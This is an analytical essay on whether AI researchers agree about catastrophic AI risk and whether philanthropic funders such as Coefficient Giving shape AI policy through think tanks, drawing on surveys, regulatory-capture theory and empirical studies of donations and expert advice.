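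| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts, mostly academics | About 10% | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
| Field, same survey | As above | As above | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk; 10.6% named malicious use |

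Field's two results together mean that at least a fifth of his respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. Experts can therefore agree that a risk deserves attention while being quite sceptical about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and worry mainly about how people use it. Their figure of 3.4% for existential risk understates concern about catastrophe, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. Some related answers also went into other categories, such as alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment. But even with existential risk included, these categories come to at most 10.4%, and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.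 Officials who put extinction first therefore do not share researchers' priorities, though they may be relying on the probabilities that researchers give.

The AI Impacts survey may err in the other direction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats respondents as forecasters and asks directly about extinction, which leaves little room for other concerns. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because many questions seemed to assume an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high. About nine in ten people contacted for each survey in the table did not respond, so none can establish what the typical researcher believes.

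There is no consensus on the probability of doom from AI. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate is well above the median because some respondents gave very high figures. Famous researchers' estimates range from Yann LeCun's 0% to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Reports of a single person's estimate can also differ. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, using a campaign group's list, while NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he told the BBC 10%. The two figures may refer to different outcomes, since "doom" often includes the permanent loss of human control as well as extinction.

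The figure of 10% appears often in estimates of AI risk, but the estimates cover different outcomes and don't amount to a settled finding. It was the AI Impacts median, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). NDTV reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% unless developers add safeguards. But the MIT definition of catastrophe included financial losses of over $100 billion, which are very different from extinction.

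Experts agree no better on timing. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* acknowledges that expected dates depend heavily on wording. One group of respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group, asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, gave an even chance only by 2116. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel that includes AI experts. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, though a commenter argues that this summary misreports the answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% thought human-level AI already existed, while 52% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough.

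Researchers also disagree about remedies. Nearly 40% of respondents to the small Cybernews poll wanted to slow the most advanced AI development. There is some common ground on accountability, since two-thirds of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues would hold AI's creators responsible for its effects. But most of them also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would make it harder to control access to dangerous ones. Bommasani argues that AI has no genuine procedure for forming a scientific consensus on policy. The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence, but he would like NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to seek agreement.

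Field suggests that sceptics have not read the arguments, an explanation for the disagreement that favours the safety network. He found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and that people who knew such terms were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation for instrumental convergence was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about AI safety. Field gave respondents short passages to read, some about catastrophic risk, and found no clear change in their views. A short passage is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that reading the arguments would be enough to produce a consensus.

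### Did funding create the apparent consensus?

Critics can argue that funding produced much of the visible agreement. Transformer reports that donors with strong ties to effective altruism support most nonprofit safety research and many of the programmes that train new researchers. Ahmed and colleagues write that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's short-lived Future Fund enlarged the community in 2022. If funders prefer applicants who share their concern, the number of people who publicly agree will grow even if nobody changes their mind.

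Money may also affect which research becomes popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a prominent safety organisation, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, "misguided". He attributes it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He is only one critic, but he has no obvious reason to discredit the field.

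But similar fears also arose without this money. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that more capable machines could come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. A few years later the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement in May 2023, had become leading figures in machine learning through their work on neural networks long before they took up AI safety. The AI Impacts surveys also support this, since most invitees were ordinary conference authors whose careers did not depend on safety grants.

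These examples show that funders did not invent the concern. They explain much less about how a view that few researchers rank first acquired so many full-time specialists. Wiener and Good left no policy institutes, and Hinton's change of mind did not produce staff trained to work in congressional offices.

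## How could funders shape policy through the institutes they pay for?

The AI safety network can employ so many full-time specialists because funders pay their salaries. The funder-influence account starts from that fact, but its supporters can mean different things by influence. Some suspect that donors tell researchers what to conclude. Others think donors only find researchers who already agree with them and hire many of them. On the second view, an institute could owe its influence to a donor even if its staff write exactly what they believe.

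### Changing views or choosing them

In funder direction, a funder changes what researchers study or recommend. Selective amplification leaves researchers' views alone. The funder pays for people it agrees with to be more numerous and better placed, so officials hear more from them than from equally qualified people who disagree. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that companies can do this by supporting people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs, rather than paying them to change their view".

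The usual defence of the institutes is that funders don't direct their work. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), a CSET spokesperson says the centre has complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and a RAND spokesperson says strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis. Even if both statements are true, a donor could still shape policy by paying to set up an institute because it likes the founders' ideas.

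The two mechanisms cover several more specific ones, and each should leave a different trace.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Trace it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | A funder offers money for work on one risk, and researchers move towards it | Output shifts after the money appears, and other topics lose staff |
| Choosing people | A funder backs applicants who share its view of the problem | Grantees held their views before the grant, while qualified dissenters went without |
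| Changing conclusions | A funder asks for edits, or renews grants only when it likes the findings | Drafts or emails that show the edits; answers to one question that differ by funder |
| Encouraging self-censorship | Researchers guess what might cost them the next grant and avoid it | Little criticism of the funder or its allies; franker remarks from former staff |
| Building careers | Courses and fellowships lead into jobs in the field | Many junior staff come from the same few programmes |
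| Placing staff | A funder pays for specialists in government offices, as with the Horizon fellowships | Payroll records, and policy texts that the specialists worked on |
| Creating several organisations | One funder supports many groups, which then endorse the same proposals | A common source of money behind apparently separate endorsements |

Changing conclusions and encouraging self-censorship are forms of funder direction. Choosing people, building careers, placing staff and creating several organisations are mostly forms of selective amplification. Choosing topics can be either. A researcher who drops a study of biased hiring software to win a grant on biological weapons has responded to funder direction, but giving a bigger budget to someone who has always studied biological weapons is selective amplification.

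Self-censorship is the hardest of these to detect, because a researcher who never criticises a donor may fear losing a grant or may have no complaint. Selective amplification is easier to document, partly because funders describe it as a success. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Coefficient Giving's grants let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through training, fellowships, conferences and new organisations. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that 80% of the alumni of MATS, a training programme it supports, go on to work in AI safety and security, including in the American government, which is roughly what the career mechanism predicts. However, people who apply for a course in AI safety usually want to work in the field already, so some of these alumni would probably have done so without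 MATS.

### How donors constrain institutes without giving orders

The sociologist Thomas Medvetz has a theory of why think tanks might adapt to their donors even if nobody tells them to. He argues that think tanks gain influence from their ambiguity, according to UC San Diego's *New book out by Professor Medvetz Think Tanks in America* (2012). They borrow from universities, government agencies, businesses and the media without taking on their clearly defined roles. In *Murky Power* (2012), Medvetz calls them boundary organisations, which combine resources that would otherwise clash.

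An institute needs money from donors, attention from journalists, recognition from politicians and enough scholarly credibility to look different from a lobbyist, so it has to keep all of these groups reasonably satisfied. Columbia Journalism Review's *Received wisdom*, a review of Medvetz's book, explains that press coverage also gives potential donors tangible evidence of an institute's influence. According to On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014), Medvetz concludes that think tanks have little capacity to question the unspoken premises of a debate or to propose policies against the interests of their donors, politicians or the media.

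He allows for exceptions. In On Think Tanks' interview *The Think Tank Scholar*, he praised the early New America Foundation for asking how to reframe the American debate on poverty. He thought it could do this because it was content to remain small and felt less pressure to seek funding.

AI safety think tanks do not fit the theory neatly. When Coefficient began to fund work on extinction from AI, the idea was far outside the accepted premises of Washington debate. A patient donor with unusual views can free an institute from having to please everyone else, as Coefficient may have done by giving CSET five years of funding at the start. The institute then depends less on journalists and politicians but much more on that donor.

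### Regulatory capture

Researchers who study regulatory capture examine how public rules come to serve private interests. In economist George Stigler's classic 1971 model, established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep new competitors out. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them.

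Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is particularly susceptible to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises his reasons: innovation is rapid, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise look for it elsewhere, and the dominant companies that supply it have their own interests. Haas's theory also begins with uncertain officials who look for advice. Evidence that officials were confused and asked for help is therefore consistent with both expert persuasion and capture.

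Wei and colleagues investigated which channels AI companies use to influence policy in the United States. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, and promised them anonymity. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels and asked which were then most relevant. Two other team members coded the transcripts independently.

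| Channel | Meaning | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain problems or solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige to win deference | 7 |
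| Media capture | Sponsored content, shared events and ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political donations, and favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up, and one that came up in every interview may still change few decisions. The sample was small and not random, and people who see a list of channels are more likely to mention the ones on it. Most interviewees did not believe industry had already captured American AI policy. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

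The study also covers only companies, so it cannot show whether philanthropists use the same channels. Experts in three interviews thought that academic capture could have an equivalent in think tanks. RAND's technology centre, which receives philanthropic gifts, carried out the research with money from gifts to RAND. There may be a good reason why the study left philanthropy out, since Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. They also acknowledge that other interests can influence policy, and refer readers to an earlier study of the AI safety network. But if a funder had influenced the choice of topic, the study would look much the same from outside, so this kind of influence is very hard to confirm.

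*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety research could serve AI developers. Companies present tests of their models as rigorous enough to support voluntary "if-then" promises about safeguards, but describe the science of testing as too young for binding law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the science's youth was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Further research then makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary promises more adequate. Developers fund some of this research through grants such as those of the AI Safety Fund, which Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to finance.

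This argument would apply to an evaluator such as METR even if all its findings were accurate, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are ineffective. But they describe what testing could do for developers and offer little evidence that it has changed a law. Amodei may have been right that the science was immature. Yew and Judge's case would be stronger if developers kept making Amodei's argument as the tests improved.

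Stigler's model and Yew and Judge's argument also predict opposite outcomes, since companies want strict licensing in the first and voluntary standards in the second. A critic who accepts both without saying when each applies could call almost any AI law captured.

### Why the type of funder matters

An AI developer can gain from having no rules, or from rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it. A philanthropist may want an outcome, such as a lower risk of a man-made pandemic, without earning anything from it. Such a donor can still influence policy, and one who thinks humanity is at stake may push harder than a funder who wants a return. A government that pays for research may want support for a policy it has already chosen.

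Some funders belong to more than one type. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, describes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as an investor, philanthropist and government adviser all at once. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged Congress to spend far more on AI, and he had invested in several AI companies, including a defence contractor. His philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, also indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office. Winters is not a neutral source, since he works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued the commission to open its meetings and records. Still, Schmidt could profit personally from the spending his commission recommended. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is a weaker conflict of interest, since he told Politico in 2023 that he would put any returns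 into his philanthropy.

People with different motives can also support the same rule. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and illegal sellers welcomed for the extra trade. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. If that is right, even a sincere philanthropist can help self-interested companies, by funding campaigners who give those companies a respectable argument. But the comparison holds only if the leading developers, who would be the bootleggers, wanted the rules.

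### The critics and the funder's replies

Two academics criticized Coefficient in Politico's investigation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms and lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the catastrophic scenarios speculative and argued that Congress gets only one chance to deal with a technology before it loses interest.

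Mike Levine, Coefficient's spokesperson, replied that the organization funds many groups that do not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. He called it "misguided" to suggest that Coefficient, its funders or its grantees were acting for financial gain. RAND's spokesperson said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

President Biden's executive order later that month gives RAND's reply some support. Tech Policy Press notes that the order's idea of safety included civil rights and disruption to work as well as biosecurity and foreign actors' training of AI models. But a president can put many subjects into one order more easily than Congress can pass several laws, so Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress still has some force.

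Raji also complained that Coefficient's network was better organised than its critics and "so homogenous" in its ideology, though the network's members disagree about remedies. Venkatasubramanian complained that the network's influence was "kind of hidden", so lawmakers might not know about the conflicts of interest behind the advice they received. Better disclosure would largely address his complaint but not Raji's, because her side would still have less money.

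Defenders of the safety groups point to richer opponents. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that Meta, which opposed regulation, had thirty lobbyists, and that IBM had about ten working full-time on AI. Coefficient is now Transformer's main funder, but the numbers are still relevant. A study that follows only Coefficient's money will miss much of what officials hear, so it will probably exaggerate Coefficient's influence.

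### Does licensing protect large companies?

Raji's most specific charge concerned a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to require companies to get a government licence before working on advanced AI. She argued that licensing would strengthen existing monopolies because only a few companies could cope with it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two likely beneficiaries, had financial and personal ties to Coefficient. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those same companies. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and would not need to comply.

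Raji and Levine are partly talking about different competitors. If the rules cover only the largest models, a start-up with a small, specialised model pays nothing, as Levine says. But Raji is right about a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would need a licence and would spend a larger share of its budget than OpenAI on the same legal and testing costs. The effect may still be small, because the cost of training already excludes nearly everyone. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that the argument about barriers to entry does not apply to billion-dollar training runs.

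Levine's reply also depends on details that lawmakers had not settled. A threshold based on computing power would apply to more start-ups as computing became cheaper, unless officials kept raising it. A licence is riskier for newcomers than a duty to report, because an official can delay or refuse a licence, and a large company can afford to lobby that official for years.

The companies' behaviour gives Raji mixed support. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt licensing. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", even though Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Coefficient's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. When California proposed much narrower duties for the largest developers, large parts of the technology industry fought them, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. AI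 Now is critical of industry-led safety policy, so it has no reason to invent opposition to regulation on the companies' part. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. On balance, there is little sign that incumbents as a group wanted strict rules to keep rivals out.

*Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes industries that themselves complain of capture to defeat regulation. That motive would not explain Raji's criticism, since she wants lawmakers to deal with the harms that AI already causes.

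On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. That same month, Coefficient awarded RAND a large grant for research on AI risk, but RAND denied that the money affected its recommendations.

The funder is unlikely to have directed the proposal, because a new grant could hardly have produced a detailed and widely circulated document within three weeks. Selective amplification explains the case much better. Politico describes Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, and he had worked in the White House with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who controlled the grant. So Coefficient could predict fairly well what kind of advice it was supporting. Alstott also told recipients that the document was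 "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because it was unfinished. Rules about published research offer less protection when a researcher circulates a proposal privately.

### What Coefficient says about its own money

Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2025 appeal for other donors that a policy group's funding sources "impact its positioning and influence in different ways". For example, it said that conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. It added that many of its leading grantees want no single donor to supply most of their budget. It also acknowledged that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures.

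Coefficient was mainly describing how a group's donors affect its standing with a political audience. It did not say that donors change a group's analysis, so the statement is poor evidence of funder direction. But Coefficient did concede that funding affects which groups have influence, which is the central claim of selective amplification.

Having more donors would reduce a single funder's influence only if they chose grantees independently. Coefficient's staff advise more than 20 individual donors who give significant sums to AI safety and security. Each donor decides where their money goes, but an official who hears from several groups with different funders could still be hearing from groups that one adviser recommended.

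### The limits of network diagrams

Critics often present this influence as a network of donors, institutes, companies and officials. Politico's investigation essentially describes such a network. Matheny, for example, worked in the White House between leading CSET and RAND, and later joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. In that network, his career connects Coefficient's money to a government and an AI company.

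A line between two names in a diagram shows an opportunity for influence. An investigator can use it to decide where to look for emails, drafts and meetings, but it does not show whether anyone used the connection or whether an official acted differently as a result. The lines can also represent very different things, such as a grant, a marriage or a job that ended years ago. Even a close connection does not guarantee agreement, as Clark's opposition to licensing shows.

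Any small specialist field would look crowded on such a diagram. Both supporters and critics told Politico that Coefficient's network grew largely because Washington had so few staff with technical expertise. With that shortage, the same few people would probably appear in universities, think tanks and government regardless of who paid them. A diagram that starts from one donor also leaves out the officials' other contacts, including the lobbyists who opposed what the donor wanted.

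Even when the date, sum and purpose of a grant are known, people can dispute its effect because they disagree about what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff describe such a dispute within the AI safety field over Coefficient's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI to succeed and so accelerated AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier, so the grant made little difference to progress, and that it may have given Coefficient some say over safety.

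## What do measurements show about money, expertise and policy advice?

Researchers can rarely determine how much difference money makes from a single case, such as Coefficient's grant to OpenAI. They can get closer by comparing many grants or by randomly assigning the advice officials receive. Economists have compared companies' gifts to American nonprofits, and political scientists have sent randomly assigned messages about AI to state legislators. Neither group studied AI safety grants, so their results apply to AI safety think tanks only by analogy.

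### Corporate gifts and comments on regulations

Before an American federal agency finalizes a rule, it generally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. A regulator may trust a company's comment more if an apparently independent charity makes the same point. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, investigated whether companies' gifts affect what charities tell regulators. They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of large American companies' foundations. The sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received corporate grants, all of which had commented on at least one rule.

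For every possible pairing of a company and a nonprofit, they recorded whether both commented on the same rule in a given year, which happened in 0.175% of cases. They then estimated how much more often it happened when the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before.

| What the comparison allows for | Increase after a gift, in percentage points | Increase relative to the 0.175% average |
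|---|---|---|
| Differences between years only | 1.167 | 667% |
| Also how active each company and nonprofit usually is | 0.727 | 415% |
| Differences between years, and each pair's usual behaviour | 0.133 | 76% |
| Each pair's usual behaviour, and yearly changes in each organisation's activity | 0.080 | 46% |

The figure in the first row mixes the effect of a gift with prior agreement. A drug company's foundation tends to support health charities, and both the company and the charities will comment on health rules whether or not money changes hands. To separate the two, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and charity in the years just after a gift with the same pair in other years. This removes the effect of anything constant about the pair, such as a shared interest in medicine. The remaining increase of 76% is large, but it is only a little over a tenth of the original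 association, so inferring influence from a list of grants can greatly overstate it.

They also looked at gifts that companies made in the year after a comment. If a company and a nonprofit had grown closer for other reasons, later gifts should predict joint comments about as well as earlier ones. In the strictest comparison, only the earlier gifts predicted them. This also counts against the idea that companies mainly reward nonprofits for past comments.

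However, a company could time a gift well without changing anyone's mind. Large companies employ specialists who monitor agencies every day, so a company may learn that a rule is coming and give money to a nonprofit that already agrees with it on that rule. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", which resembles selective amplification. They contrast it with "comments-for-sale", a form of funder direction in which a nonprofit changes its comments in return for money. They add that facilitation can still mislead a regulator who does not know about the gift and assumes the nonprofit chose to comment independently.

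The method also cannot detect the influence of a donor who pays every year, because it relies on changes in funding. This limit matters for AI safety institutes such as CSET, which has depended on one donor since it opened and so has no unfunded years to compare with its funded ones.

### Did the money change what nonprofits wrote?

Bertrand and colleagues tried to answer this by comparing the wording of comments. They converted each comment into a list of numbers summarising its vocabulary, with extra weight on unusual words, and calculated how similar the lists were. After a gift, a nonprofit's comments were more similar to the donor's than usual for that pair, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This shift is small and statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. When they compared similar companies and nonprofits that commented to the same agency,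 the estimate fell to 3.2%, again significant only at the 10% level.

Similar words can express opposite opinions, so Bertrand and colleagues also scored how negative each comment was. Gifts made no clear difference to how closely the donor's and the nonprofit's scores matched. They conclude that nonprofits were probably not using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. There is also no sign that nonprofits moved towards their donors' opinions, as they would if donations bought comments. But a count of negative words is a crude measure of opinion, so the result is weak evidence on either point.

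One of their examples shows how hard it is to interpret similar comments. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve poorer families' access to housing and credit. In 2011, both objected to parts of a mortgage rule that would have encouraged 20% down payments. The bank wanted to lend more freely, but Greenlining had its own reason to object, since large down payments make it harder for poorer families to buy homes.

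Funder influence is much clearer in other cases. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, received $225,000 from an electricity company and filed comments copied from the company's lobbying material. Its director later said that the branch had to support the company's position to get the money. Peabody Coal stopped funding the NAACP's St. Louis branch after the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. These cases prove that funders do direct some of the groups they fund, but they became public because they were scandalous, so they cannot show how common this is.

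Internal records from Mobil's foundation suggest that the company funded researchers because it expected to benefit from views they already held. In 1993 the foundation's staff recommended $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda, noting that one scientist's findings there generally supported the oil industry. They also proposed $12,500 for a Harvard centre on risk analysis that had already influenced clean-air legislation. This fits selective amplification of existing views better than direction by the funder.

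Bertrand and colleagues have only limited evidence specific to research and policy groups. These groups comment more than the average nonprofit, but a corporate gift seems less likely to prompt them to comment. The second difference is marginally significant at best. If it is real, the average result for nonprofits probably overstates how much a corporate gift would influence a think tank.

Justin Farrell's *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) comes closer to the work of think tanks. Farrell analysed 40,785 texts produced between 1993 and 2013 by 164 organisations that opposed action on climate change. Organisations with corporate funding, which he identified by money from ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations, were more likely to write texts meant to polarise the issue, and they emphasised different themes over time. The Koch foundations also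 have ideological aims, which makes them a somewhat better comparison for Coefficient than an ordinary corporate foundation. But the money was not assigned at random, and donors may have chosen organisations whose message they already liked, so the study doesn't show whether the funding or the content came first.

### Do legislators respond to expertise?

The expert-consensus account predicts that officials will want expert advice on a technical subject they do not understand. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested part of this prediction. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, each randomly assigned one of six messages. Some messages contained expert information and a fact sheet, while others told a story, such as one about a man mistakenly arrested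 because of facial recognition. A control group received only background on the organisation. The messages also emphasised either economic and technological competition or ethics.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether recipients clicked on links and whether they registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories increased it by 34%. A later article for general readers, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), gave the increase for stories as 30%. On either figure, expert information and stories worked about equally well. Ethical messages attracted as much engagement as economic ones.

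Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of grants. But the experiment measured engagement, not votes, and a legislator can attend a webinar and still ignore its content. The percentages are also relative, so if few offices in the control group responded, a 28% increase could mean only a few more clicks. Schiff and Schiff varied the message but not the sender, so they could not test whether legislators trusted the think tank because of its expertise. They also did not test whether agreement among experts made advice more persuasive, which is central to Haas's theory.

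Some of the results do fit that theory. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as expected if inexperienced officials look for advice. But better-resourced legislatures also engaged more, so the officials who most needed help were not always the ones who took it. The success of stories is harder to explain this way. If a story about one arrest attracts as much interest as a fact sheet, an institute can gain an audience without recognised expertise. That would also help critics of AI safety groups, who have many documented cases of present harm to describe.

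The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how he briefed about 75 members of a southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator. He could then compare the positions of legislators who had and had not been briefed on the same bill, which tests persuasion better than clicks do. But Zelizer worked on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a common interest. Legislators may have trusted his briefings partly because colleagues had organised them, so they might be less receptive to an outside institute.

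Two other studies suggest that experts influenced early AI policy. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and points to deference to nonpartisan experts as one reason for early compromise on AI bills. However, the survey covers under 2% of the country's state legislators, and politicians may prefer to say they followed experts rather than donors or party leaders. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) uses federal documents, news coverage and social media, and concludes that experts mainly drove the early American agenda while the public had little role. It does not explain why officials heard some experts more than others.

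### Who supplies evidence to AI regulators?

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined public comments on AI regulation. They selected 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, choosing only those that had led to some government response. These had attracted 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after they removed short submissions, duplicates and files they could not analyse. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length.

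| Type of commenter | All citations, compared with businesses | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

According to one theory of regulatory capture, companies overwhelm officials with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little support for this in the comments alone, since businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation and relied mostly on websites. But companies have other ways to reach officials, including lobbying and congressional testimony, so those that cite little evidence in their comments may still be influential.

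Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options officials consider. They base this on the number and variety of sources these organisations cite. The label seems too generous, because an organisation can cite fifty sources that all support one policy. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment supports. The data also have no separate category for think tanks, so the averages cannot show how AI safety institutes behave.

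Their findings on self-citation are more useful for judging individual institutes. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. But 38 commenters accounted for about 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organisations, more than any other type. Self-citation is not necessarily a fault, since an institute often knows its own research best, but a comment that relies mainly on the commenter's own reports gives a regulator little independent confirmation.

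The study does not measure whether regulators used any of this evidence. Many of the proposals had not yet become regulations, so there was no final text to check for an effect. Tran and colleagues summarise other research with mixed results. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited comments, they did not change the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to defend their rules in court.

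Love's finding also affects how to interpret *Hall of Mirrors*. When a company and its recent grantee both commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule resembled the company's comment more closely, by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company about 33% more often. Bertrand and colleagues did not measure changes to the binding rules, so these results show that a company gets more attention from the agency when its grantee also comments, but not whether it gets the rule it wants.

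Tran and colleagues cite a finding by Suh and Byrne that preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, rose from 5% of the research cited in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The AI safety network often publishes outside journals, and this is evidently less of an obstacle to reaching officials than it once was. Preprints made up a similar share, 42%, of the research cited in the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than another.

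Another study in their summary, by Furnas and colleagues, compared the science that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5% of the cited papers had citations from both partisan sides. A Republican committee and a conservative think tank may therefore cite the same research because the think tank persuaded the committee, or because both already preferred research that suited them. Neither citation study shows how often AI policy documents rely on AI safety think tanks.

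### What to expect of AI safety institutes

None of these studies isolates the effect of an AI safety grant on what an institute recommends. If philanthropic grants work like corporate gifts, they probably lead officials to hear from the recipients more often. They are less likely to change what the recipients recommend, because the evidence for that effect is weak even among companies' grantees. Officials who are new to AI will probably pay some attention to an institute's advice, though they may pay just as much to a good story from its opponents.

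However, corporate gifts may be a poor guide to ideological philanthropy. A company often wants support on a particular rule, so its gifts and a nonprofit's comments can come within a short time of each other. Coefficient gave CSET five years of funding at the start, before anyone could know which AI rules would matter in the fifth year. Even if that grant had a large effect on policy, a test based on gifts made just before a comment might not detect it.

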